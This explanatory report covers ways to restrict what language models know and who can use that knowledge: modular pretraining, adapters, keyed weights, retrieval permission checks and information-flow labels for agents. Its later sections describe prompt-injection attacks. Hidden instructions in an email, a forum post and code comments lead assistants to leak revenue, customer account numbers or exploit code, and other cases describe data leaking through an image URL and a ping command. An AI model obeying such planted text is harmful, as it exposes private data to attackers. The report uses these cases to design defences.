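The strictest setting has a serious drawback for access control, because a vetted biologist would gain little from access to the full model. Even before the researchers deleted anything, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights raised that figure to 70%, but the model then kept more biology after deletion, matching an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute instead of 1%.

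### A core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model for this purpose. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came out of a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a much smaller block, called a module, for each restricted subject. The output of the combined blocks is

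h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the set of activations entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch, set to 1 for on or 0 for off, and m₁ is always 1. To switch off virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer.

During training, the software sets which parts of the model are active and which parts learn for each batch of text. The table gives the settings from the main experiment. Here "core" includes all the other shared weights, such as the attention heads.

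| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Everything active |
| Text on a restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module every time, the core 50% of the time |

Occasionally switching on a random module during training teaches the core to work both with and without modules. Deliberately letting the core learn from half of the restricted batches makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off. Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns about a restricted subject, but in the main experiment they were frozen for only half of the restricted batches.

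### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ steps in its full training

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps. If a GRAM model with virology switched off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 10,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict virology papers equally well. Ratios above 1 are possible because the researchers fit a curve to the ordinary model's progress and extend it.

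A ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half the knowledge is gone. Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a half-trained model has much more than half of its final ability. Even a model trained without any virology papers scores well above zero, since it can predict much of their text from general English and science.

The ratio also measures the downside of the deliberate leak. In a small experiment with children's stories, the researchers went from letting no restricted batches update the core to letting all of them do so. The ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics that were switched on and from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics that were switched off.

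### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared five versions, one with only the core and four that each added a single subject.

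The table shows average compute ratios from Roland and colleagues. The adapters are small add-ons trained on top of a filtered model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
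| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM came close to matching the filtered models with a fifth of their training compute, because it needed one training run instead of five. The saving depends on how many versions a developer wants. With one public and one restricted version, GRAM would halve the compute. With four modules that can each be switched on or off, one run gives 16 versions.

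The averages hide large differences between subjects. The next table shows the results with only the virology part on and with all four parts on.

| Subject | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
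| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Switching off the Lisp module removed nearly everything the model had gained from Lisp code, but switching off the cybersecurity module set the model back by only a quarter of its training, probably because the general text included other code and scientific papers. For virology, the published averages imply a ratio of roughly 0.7 with the virology module off, if the ratio depends little on which other module is on.

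GRAM also handled combinations better than the adapters did, although it had never trained with all its modules on. With everything turned on, GRAM lost 6 points on general text and the adapters lost 19.

### How hard the researchers tried to bring it back

To test whether a subject was gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages about it, roughly half a million tokens. They trained on the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. MaxEnt's ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.91, so most of the knowledge had still been in its weights. GRAM's rose from 0.54 to 0.63.

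The attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models used about 300 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many as the half a million used here. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models.

The protection a switch gives also depends on who controls the switch. If the developer runs the model, the switch is on the developer's servers, and no prompt can turn on a module. Someone who steals the complete weights can turn on every module. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to delete the restricted modules first, not just switch them off.

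GRAM also did better than filtering when labels were missing. In a test of models with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid half of the labels. GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filtered and adapter models. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.85 for the others. The researchers hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document.

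### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The table shows the average ratio for the removed subjects at five of those sizes.

| Parameters | GRAM | Filtering | GRAM after fine-tuning | Filtering after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
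| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and removal set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size. This is encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs, and the ratio barely fell between them.
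- Lisp pulls the average down. An average of 0.42 doesn't show that cybersecurity, the most stubborn subject at 800 million parameters, became easier to remove.
- The fine-tuning attack always used half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of the text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so part of the apparent gain in resistance comes from a relatively weaker attack.
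- A ratio compares models of equal size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

Llama 3.1 405B has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model, and developers sometimes train models on 150 times as many tokens as were used for that GRAM model. A model trained on that much general text has more chances to learn a removed subject indirectly.

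Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them to plan an attack.

The results justify a trial on a much larger model, but not dropping the classifiers that now protect such models. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

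### One adapter for each kind of data

The adapters in these experiments use a simpler design. The developer trains a base model on general text and freezes it, then trains a small set of extra weights on each restricted collection. For a weight matrix W, the usual kind of adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Without the adapter, the model uses W alone. AdapterSwap, a 2024 system, uses this to control access. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AdapterSwap limits which collections' adapters the software may load to answer a question. Permissioned LLMs, a 2025 proposal for company data, likewise ties adapters to employees' access rights.

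The developer withholds the adapter from any user without permission, or from everyone who downloads the base model. The base model never trains on the restricted collection, so leaks come from text that someone put in the wrong collection or from facts that also appear in the general text. Anyone allowed to use the adapter can ask about everything it learned, so it can't give its users different levels of access.

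Adapters matched GRAM at every size. Roland and colleagues warn that their experiment suited adapters, because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once. Adapters are small and may not have enough capacity to learn a subject with far more data. This matters less for a company with a few thousand documents, which can add adapters to an existing model instead of pretraining a new one.

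### A secret key for published weights

GRAM and adapters protect a published model only if the developer leaves out the restricted part. El Feghali and colleagues instead publish all the weights and withhold a key. The key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. As published, the model has only its public abilities. The swaps rearrange the same weights into a model that also has the private abilities.

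The developer can't add a key to a finished model, because rearranging its weights would wreck it. The researchers therefore pretrained both arrangements together on public text. They then applied the key and fine-tuned only the movable weights on private data, while penalizing any change in the public version's behaviour. Pretraining the second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the cost.

In a model with 180 million parameters, the keyed version memorized all the details in 400 invented biographies, and the public version could recall none. The researchers tried to extract them in two ways:

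- They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes.
- They applied part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of it.

These tests found no leak into the public version, but they covered only a few attacks on small models. A simple check of the weights' sizes could also partly identify which ones the key moves, though not where they go. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security. They also tested extraction only on the biographies, so it is unclear whether a broader ability, such as the Spanish they locked in another model, would be as hard to recover.

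The key is under 300 kilobytes even for a model with 100 billion parameters, so it is easy to distribute or leak. If it leaks, the developer can't make copies that people have already downloaded require a new key.

### Facts kept outside the model

Limited memory language models, introduced in 2025, are designed to keep facts out of the weights altogether. They are pretrained on text in which factual details, such as a person's date of birth, come with a lookup in an external database. The retrieved values don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to look up a fact instead of memorizing it.

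The developer then withholds a database entry, and ordinary permissions can control who may read it. Deleting or correcting the entry changes what the model can look up, without retraining. The shared weights can still learn a fact if it was not marked when the training text was prepared, or if the surrounding sentences imply it. The design suits facts with a clear owner and a short value, such as a salary, but know-how spread across hundreds of papers is much harder to turn into entries.

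### Facts come out more cleanly than reasoning

The best evidence on single facts comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with a separate switch for each article. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. The software used each article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared neurons were active when the model processed that article.

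Facts that appeared in only one article were stored in that article's neurons, because the shared neurons were also used for millions of other articles. When the researchers switched an article off, the model mostly lost the facts found only there and kept those that other articles repeated or that it could infer from the rest of its knowledge. A model retrained without the article behaved in much the same way.

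The design works less well for permanent deletion. If an article's neurons are left in place, anyone who has the weights and knows the title can switch them back on. But deleting them damages the model's knowledge of other articles, because each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Deleting the neurons for 100 articles would remove about 70% of the pool.

Reasoning is harder to separate than factual knowledge, because a model uses the same reasoning for many subjects. A virology module can store the names and properties of viruses, which rarely appear in general text. There is no similar reason for the ability to plan an experiment or find an error in an argument to be stored there, since general text teaches those skills too. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences, switching off a module mainly hurt the prediction of specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission",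 and did not affect ordinary words and grammar.

Some harmful abilities may consist largely of skills that harmless work also needs. Cloud and colleagues note that knowledge of biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so removing the ability to make one may unavoidably damage the model's knowledge of biology. The ability to make new discoveries, such as Claude's attack on the signature scheme HAWK, is a harder case. Nobody has shown that a developer could put that ability in a module and leave the rest of the model good at mathematics.

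As with data filtering, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one commenter argued that removal would still help, because the model would first have to read a lot of virology and the developer could notice this and step in. The developer can do this only while it runs the model and can see the prompts.

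## Who may use a model trained on restricted documents?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its internal files, including personnel records, and offers it to all staff. The file server blocks a sales assistant who tries to open the senior managers' pay scales, but the model may answer a question about them. Even a paraphrase would reveal the pay scales, and the model might include one by accident while helping with an ordinary email.

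### The all-documents rule

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that users may use a model tuned on restricted documents only if they are authorized to read every document used to tune it. If the model learned from files that Alice and Charlie can read but Bob can't, Alice and Charlie may use it and Bob may not.

The rule works even if users can extract everything the model learned from the documents. Anyone who has the base model and can read all the documents could, in principle, run the same training. Even by jailbreaking the model or copying its tuned weights, they therefore can't learn anything about the documents that they couldn't have learned by reading them.

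This reasoning holds only if the company started from a publicly pretrained model, whose contents count as open to everyone. If it started from a model that it had already tuned on last year's contracts, the rule applies to those contracts too. The rule also does not address hazardous knowledge that the base model learned in pretraining.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reject filters as a substitute because filters only make a leak less likely. They also reject differential privacy, because protecting all of a department's related records together would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

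The rule is arguably stricter than the evidence on extraction requires. It excludes Bob if he lacks permission to read even one of thousands of training files, yet in the experiments with planted contact details, models rarely reproduced a detail that appeared only once. The argument for strictness is that nobody can list what the weights have retained, so the company can't tell which files it could safely ignore. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much Bob would learn from a model the rule forbids him to use, or how useful the permitted models are.

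### Choosing the users and the documents together

If a company tunes a model on all its files, it may be that nobody is allowed to read them all, in which case nobody is allowed to use the model. The company has to choose the training documents and the users together.

Bhatt and colleagues represent this problem as a graph in which each user and each document is a point, and a link joins a user to each document that the user may read. A biclique is a group of users and a group of documents in which every user has a link to every document. The company can therefore tune a model on the documents in any biclique and offer it to the users in that biclique without breaking the rule.

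Take four documents. Document 1 is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie, documents 2 and 3 are open to Alice and Charlie, and document 4 is open only to Alice. The software starts from each distinct access list, finds every document that all the people on it can read, and multiplies the number of people by the number of documents:

| Users | Documents that all of them can read | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
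| Alice and Charlie | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The second option has the most links, so the company tunes the model on documents 1 to 3 and offers it to Alice and Charlie. Bob gets no tuned model, and Alice's model isn't tuned on document 4.

The more people a model serves, the fewer documents it can generally be trained on. A company-wide model can be trained only on files that every employee may read, which may exclude most of the material that would make it useful. A separate model for each employee could use everything that employee may read, but training and maintaining thousands of models would cost far too much.

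Counting links between users and documents is a crude way to settle this, because a model for one director who alone can read 10,000 documents scores 10,000, while a model for 500 employees based on 15 shared handbooks scores 7,500. The method therefore lets the administrator set minimum numbers of users and documents. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to important users or documents.

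The method can also miss the best answer. If three documents are each open to Alice, Bob and a different third person, each access list scores 3. Alice and Bob can both read all three, so that pair would score 6, but the software never tries it because no document has exactly that access list. No known method finds the largest biclique quickly in every case, so some shortcut is necessary. This one should do well in companies where a few groups control access to most of the files.

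### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft built a version of this method into Copilot Tuning, a service that lets large customers fine-tune models on files from SharePoint, its document-sharing system. The person making the model selects the files and the security groups that will use the model. According to Microsoft's instructions, the software leaves out any file those groups can't read. It also suggests other groups that would allow more files into the training data. Only members of the selected groups can then use the model in agents.

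During the 2026 preview, Microsoft limited the service to organizations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company has since been redesigning the service around a "skill-based architecture" and plans to begin general release in December 2026. The details here come from the earlier version.

### When permissions change or were wrong

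Copilot Tuning trains on a snapshot, a copy of the selected files and their access lists as they were when the copy was made. In its guide for administrators, Microsoft warns that the snapshot doesn't change when the original files do. The customer's rules for the originals, such as how long to keep them, don't apply to the snapshot either.

Suppose Charlie changes jobs and may no longer read document 2. Under the all-documents rule, Charlie must lose access to the whole model, even though Charlie may still read documents 1 and 3. The company can easily block Charlie while it runs the model on its own systems, but noticing that it needs to is harder. If Charlie leaves a security group that controls access to both document 2 and the model, Charlie loses access to both at once. But if the owner of document 2 removes that group from the document's permissions, the model's list of users apparently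 doesn't change.

The owner of a tuned agent can also share it with new people at any time. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention checking, when the agent is shared, whether those people are allowed to read the training documents, so a cautious company would check this itself.

Blocking users isn't enough if the company has to delete a document altogether, because the model may still contain it. Microsoft tells customers to retrain the model after a valid deletion request under data protection law. A single training run takes up to 24 hours, which is manageable, but a model based on many files may need retraining often. If a model learned from 1,000 documents and each has a 0.1% chance per month of becoming more restricted, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is

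1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A company could deal with this by suspending the affected users at once and retraining on a fixed schedule.

A wrong access list is worse, because the check won't detect the error. If someone accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the software would accept it as training data for a model that everyone can use. This mistake is common enough that Microsoft publishes guidance on the usual causes of "oversharing" in SharePoint. Correcting the list protects the spreadsheet immediately, but the model may keep revealing salaries until the company withdraws or retrains it. Companies therefore need to check their access lists before tuning. Bhatt and colleagues leave both changing and mistaken lists to future work.

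### Blending two models

The all-documents rule can leave a small department with too few files to tune a good model. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) describes a way for departments to benefit from each other's files while keeping most of their secrets from one another.

They group documents by access level, split the levels at random into two halves, and fine-tune one model on each half. To choose the next token, the software combines the two models' predictions as in the earlier example of a memorized account number, by taking the lower of their values for each token. The value measures the token's probability against what is typical for that model:

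r(token) = p(token) ÷ geometric mean of p over all tokens

The company's usual phrasing survives because it appears in both halves of the data, but a secret that only one model has learned is mostly lost.

People who are allowed to know the account number need a different pair of models. If their department's files went into the first half, the developer also fine-tunes a copy of the second model on those files. Both models then give the right digits a high probability, and so does the blend.

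Segal and colleagues tested this with film reviews and recipes, treating each of 50 films and ten kinds of dish as a separate access level. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text from an access level its user may read, so lower is better. The attack score measures how well an attacker could tell restricted details, such as cast members' names, from decoys, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

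| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The blend predicted almost as well as a single model trained on everything, and much better than separate models. But it still leaked a little, especially about the films. It also breaks the all-documents rule, because every answer depends partly on files the user may not be allowed to read. Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the blend can favour a token compared with either model, which is weaker than a guarantee that nothing leaks.

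The protection also requires that the two halves share no secrets. If the legal and sales departments both have files about a planned merger, the developer has to put both departments in the same half. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can separate their files this way, but they haven't tested it. Personnel files could make the separation difficult, since they contain information about people in every department.

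Running two models also roughly doubles the computation needed for each answer. The experiments used a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, chosen partly because it contained little information about the films. They didn't cover users with several access levels.

### Checking permission at each request

With retrieval, the company keeps restricted files out of training, and the software adds to each prompt only documents that the person asking may read. Microsoft engineers describe a system that copies each document's permissions into the search index and filters results by the user's identity. If Charlie loses access to document 2, the company updates an index entry instead of retraining a model. The index can also be out of date until the next update.

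Checking who asks isn't enough if somebody else will read the answer. In an attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains hidden instructions for her AI assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The assistant finds a figure of $7 million in Alice's mailbox and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing unusual and sends it.

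To prevent this, the software would check the permissions of everyone who will receive the text. If Bob may not read the revenue figure, the software would leave it out or ask Alice for explicit consent. Likewise, a reply to Bob should come from a tuned model only if he would be allowed to use that model. If he works for another company, the reply may have to come from the public base model.

### Which design suits which data

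Retrieval is better than training for facts that change, that only some employees may see, or that the company may have to delete. Salaries and medical notes meet all three conditions. A permission check for each document is also much easier to audit than a model's weights.

Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a model how a company writes or the vocabulary of a specialized field. Segal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that retrieval alone may not be enough for this. A tuned model also needs less background text in each prompt, which makes it cheaper to run. Fine-tuning works best when a large group can read the same files and those files rarely change.

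A company can combine tuning and retrieval. In the personnel example, it could tune a model on letter templates and policies that all staff may read, then retrieve a salary only when a payroll manager asks for it. If it needs several tuned models, it could train a separate adapter for each department and use the all-documents rule to decide who may use each one.

DOMBA makes sense in a narrower set of cases, where departments have too little data of their own, their secrets don't overlap, and a small leak would be tolerable, which rules out most personnel files.

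### Models and classified data

Intelligence agencies face an especially strict version of the problem because they give people access to secrets only as their work requires. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst working on Iraq could then ask for the real names of agents in Asia.

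Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in retrieval as an alternative to training. In the systems German describes, the Iraq analyst's assistant searches only documents that the analyst is cleared to read. It passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers, often with settings that erase the questions and answers after the session. The model never trains on the documents. Ask Sage, which sells such a system, had 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 US government agencies.

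In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearance to see it, and tests on unclassified data would come first.

Later reports describe using models on classified networks, not training them on classified files. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with seven companies to deploy their systems on those networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a senior official who said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models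 to other companies' models.

If the Pentagon trains a model on classified files, a secure data centre would help keep outsiders away from the weights, but it wouldn't enforce differences in what the people allowed inside may read. Two analysts with the same level of clearance may be entitled to read different files. Under the all-documents rule, a model trained on both analysts' files would be open only to people entitled to read all of them, and an agency that divides its secrets carefully may have very few such people.

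## How should an agent's permissions account for what the model already knows?

A permission system can treat a model's weights as another data source, with its own list of people who may receive information from it. This changes little for an agent that runs on an ordinary public model. But if a company has tuned the model on private records, or if only vetted users may run it, even an agent without access to a mailbox or database can give a stranger information they couldn't get elsewhere.

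### Labels that follow the data

An access control list determines who may open a file, but not where the contents go afterwards. Information-flow control, a computer security technique from the 1970s, restricts where they can go. Software labels each piece of data and works out a label for anything made from it. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a program may read someone's location but may not send it over an outside network without anonymizing it first.

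A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data, while an integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. The operation that combines two labels is called a join, written ⊔. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both. When integrity labels are joined, the result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

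Any part of a prompt can affect any part of a model's answer, so the cautious assumption is that the answer draws on everything that went in. The weights go into every answer too, which gives

label(output) = label(prompt) ⊔ label(weights)

or, in terms of who may read the text,

readers(output) = readers(prompt) ∩ readers(weights)

Suppose a company tunes a model on letters that only Alice and Bob may read. If the model summarizes a public web page, only Alice and Bob may read the summary.

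Researchers at Microsoft put labels on weights in this way in 2023. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, give a model trained on public data a public label. They set a strict condition, called non-interference, for any system that also uses private data. For a group of users U and any two document collections D and D′,

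if D_U = D′_U, then P[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = P[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

Here D_U is the part of D that everyone in the group may read, f(x, D, U) is the system's answer to question x, and S is any set of possible answers. In words, documents that someone in the group may not read do not affect the answers the group gets.

A model tuned on a whole private collection can't guarantee this for anyone allowed to read only part of it. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore describe opening the model to more people as declassification, a deliberate decision to widen access to the data. Their reasoning leads to the same restriction as the all-documents rule Bhatt and colleagues later proposed.

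### What FIDES and CaMeL assume

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks labels while an agent works. Each time the model responds, the software gives the response the combined label of the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. Before the agent uses a tool, the software can make two checks:

- For an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, everything that led to the action must be trusted.
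- For an action that sends information out, everyone who will receive the information must be on its list of readers.

The label on a response has no term for the weights because Costa and colleagues' threat model assumes that the language model is "trusted and public". Joining any label with "public" leaves it unchanged, so the term for the weights drops out of the formula. This was probably a deliberate simplification, since six of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 paper. It suited their experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, models that any customer could use.

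The assumption is wrong if a company runs FIDES with a model tuned on private files. FIDES treats the opening system message as public by default but accepts other labels, so it seems an administrator could easily correct this by giving that message the weights' label. Every later response would then inherit it. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has reported testing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted data (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). The plan is code, and the software that runs it tracks where each value came from. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL also records who may receive each value and applies separate rules for each tool.

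*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a system that treats the model as a black box and labels inputs by their origin. That description includes no label for the weights, and text that the model supplies from its training can't be traced to any input. Suppose the quarantined model has to find a contact number on a web page, and fills in a customer's number from its tuning data. If the label depends only on the inputs, the software will treat the number as if it came from the public page and mark it as untrusted but not as private.

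### Testing the Rule of Two in four cases

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an [AC] agent processes untrusted input [A] and can act or communicate externally [C], but has no access to sensitive systems or private data [B]. Every model has memorized something, so one could argue that every [AC] agent is really [ABC].

The label formula suggests a narrower test, in which the weights give an agent property [B] if the agent's output can reach someone who isn't allowed to use the model directly. This test is an inference and not part of Meta's rule. The answers in the four cases below are also inferences, based on the rule's wording and the evidence on extraction.

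Suppose the agent runs on an open-weight model, or on a commercial one that anyone can pay to use. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page might get the agent to write out something the model memorized, but they could have asked the model directly, as many times as they liked, without the risk that the agent's owner would notice. At most, they gain free use of the model and someone else's account to hide behind. The weights may well contain a stranger's phone number, but this agent adds almost nothing to that danger. In this case the claim fails, and [AC] is an accurate description.

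The claim holds for a model tuned on private records, because the attacker has no other way to question it. How much they would get is uncertain, because an attacker can extract far fewer details without knowing the wording that came before them. But a company can't list what its model has retained, so it should assume the agent has [B].

Suppose a vetted security firm uses Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, in an agent that reviews public code and posts comments on it. An outsider hides an instruction in the code telling the agent to write an exploit for a different program and include it in a comment. If the agent obeys, the outsider gets to use an ability that Anthropic withheld from them.

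OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for. In the code review example, the firm's credentials are genuine but the instruction comes from someone else.

Whether this agent has [B] depends on whether a restricted model counts as a "sensitive system", which Meta's examples don't settle. It is safer to assume it does and have the agent report only to the firm's own staff. The attack would also be difficult. Anthropic's tests suggest writing an exploit takes many steps, so a hidden instruction would have to keep the agent on the wrong task for a long time without anyone noticing.

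When a public model contains hazardous knowledge, the risk comes from the user, who can simply ask for it. Removing [A], [B] or [C] doesn't help, because a chatbot with none of the three properties can still explain how to make a poison. Labels don't help either, because the user is allowed to read whatever the model writes. FIDES and Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, both treat the user's messages as trusted. This case needs the methods described in earlier sections, such as data filtering, classifiers and vetting.

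### A support agent that browses the web

Suppose a company that sells internet routers fine-tunes a model on 50,000 support tickets, which contain names, addresses and account numbers. The company's support staff are allowed to read every ticket. They use the model in an agent that looks up faults on the web and drafts replies for them to send.

An attacker posts a message on a router forum with hidden text instructing any AI assistant to open a web page whose address ends in a named customer's account number. When an agent reads the message, its model fills in the number from its weights, without the agent opening a customer database. The agent's request for the page then sends the number to the attacker's server.

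If the software treats the weights as public, the conversation's label changes from "trusted, public" to "untrusted, public" when the agent reads the forum. The request passes the confidentiality check because nothing in it has a private label. The integrity check would stop the request if the company counted page requests as actions with consequences. But then the agent couldn't follow a link after reading any untrusted page, so a company might well exempt page requests. Costa and colleagues also let some tools run after the agent had read untrusted data, provided that no confidential data left the system.

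With the weights labelled "support staff only", the conversation's label becomes "untrusted, support staff only", and the software blocks the request. It would also block every other page request the tuned model writes, so the company needs to change the design and has four main options.

| Repair | Resulting design | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Browse with a separate public model | The browsing model is [AC] and the tuned model is [AB] | The cost of a second model, and searches informed by past tickets |
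| Close outside communication | [AB] | Live search, web forms and automatic replies |
| Admit only trusted input | [BC] | Forums, and customers' messages that nobody has checked |
| Move the tickets to a permission-checked store | The weights no longer add [B] | Some of what tuning taught the model, and the savings from short prompts |

**A separate browsing model** solves the problem only if the tuned model doesn't write the searches, because a search is also outgoing text. Staff could type the searches themselves, or the tuned model could choose from a fixed list of 100 fault codes. Each choice can carry at most log₂100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A random nine-digit account number contains about 30 bits, so five searches could in principle reveal it, but only if earlier results contained hidden instructions on which codes to pick.

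**Closing outside communication** is hard because every request for a live page sends something to the site's server. An agent without outside communication would have to read copies that other software had saved in advance. Some outgoing channels are also easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which ChatGPT's Mac app leaked conversations by loading an invisible image, with the user's data in the image's web address. In another attack, Claude Code leaked secrets through "ping", a command for testing connections, which didn't need approval even though many other commands that could send data out did.

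**Admitting only trusted input** would limit the agent to sources such as the company's own manuals, so it would miss faults reported so far only on forums. Customers' emails are untrusted too, so staff would have to check or retype each one, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. This restriction also doesn't prevent accidents. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can make harmful mistakes even when all its data is trusted. For example, the tuned model might put a customer's address in an ordinary search.

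**Moving the tickets** means replacing the tuned model with a public one and retrieving tickets when staff need them. The agent could still read private data, browse and communicate, so the software would have to track labels during each session. But the software can detect when private data enters the prompt, so the agent can browse freely until it opens a ticket. After that, the software restricts where the agent's output may go.

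An experiment by Wutschitz and colleagues gives some evidence on how well retrieval replaces tuning. They gave GPT-3 the first quarter of scientific abstracts and measured how badly it predicted the rest, so lower scores are better. On one collection, GPT-3 scored 10.5 without extra data, 10.3 after tuning on all the articles, and 9.5 when it could retrieve other articles by each abstract's authors. These results may not carry over to newer models or to answering customers, which is quite different from predicting abstracts.

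Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that tuning probably works better than retrieval for combining knowledge from many sources. That could matter to the router company if a fault shows up only as a pattern across hundreds of tickets, because a prompt holds only a few of them.

Moving the tickets still looks like the best fix for this agent, because its job depends on forums and customers' messages. If the company can't replace the tuned model soon, a separate browsing model is a reasonable stopgap. It wouldn't be enough if customers chatted with the agent directly, because each reply from the tuned model would go to someone who isn't allowed to read other customers' tickets, and the model could leak them without any attack.

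### When every answer becomes sensitive

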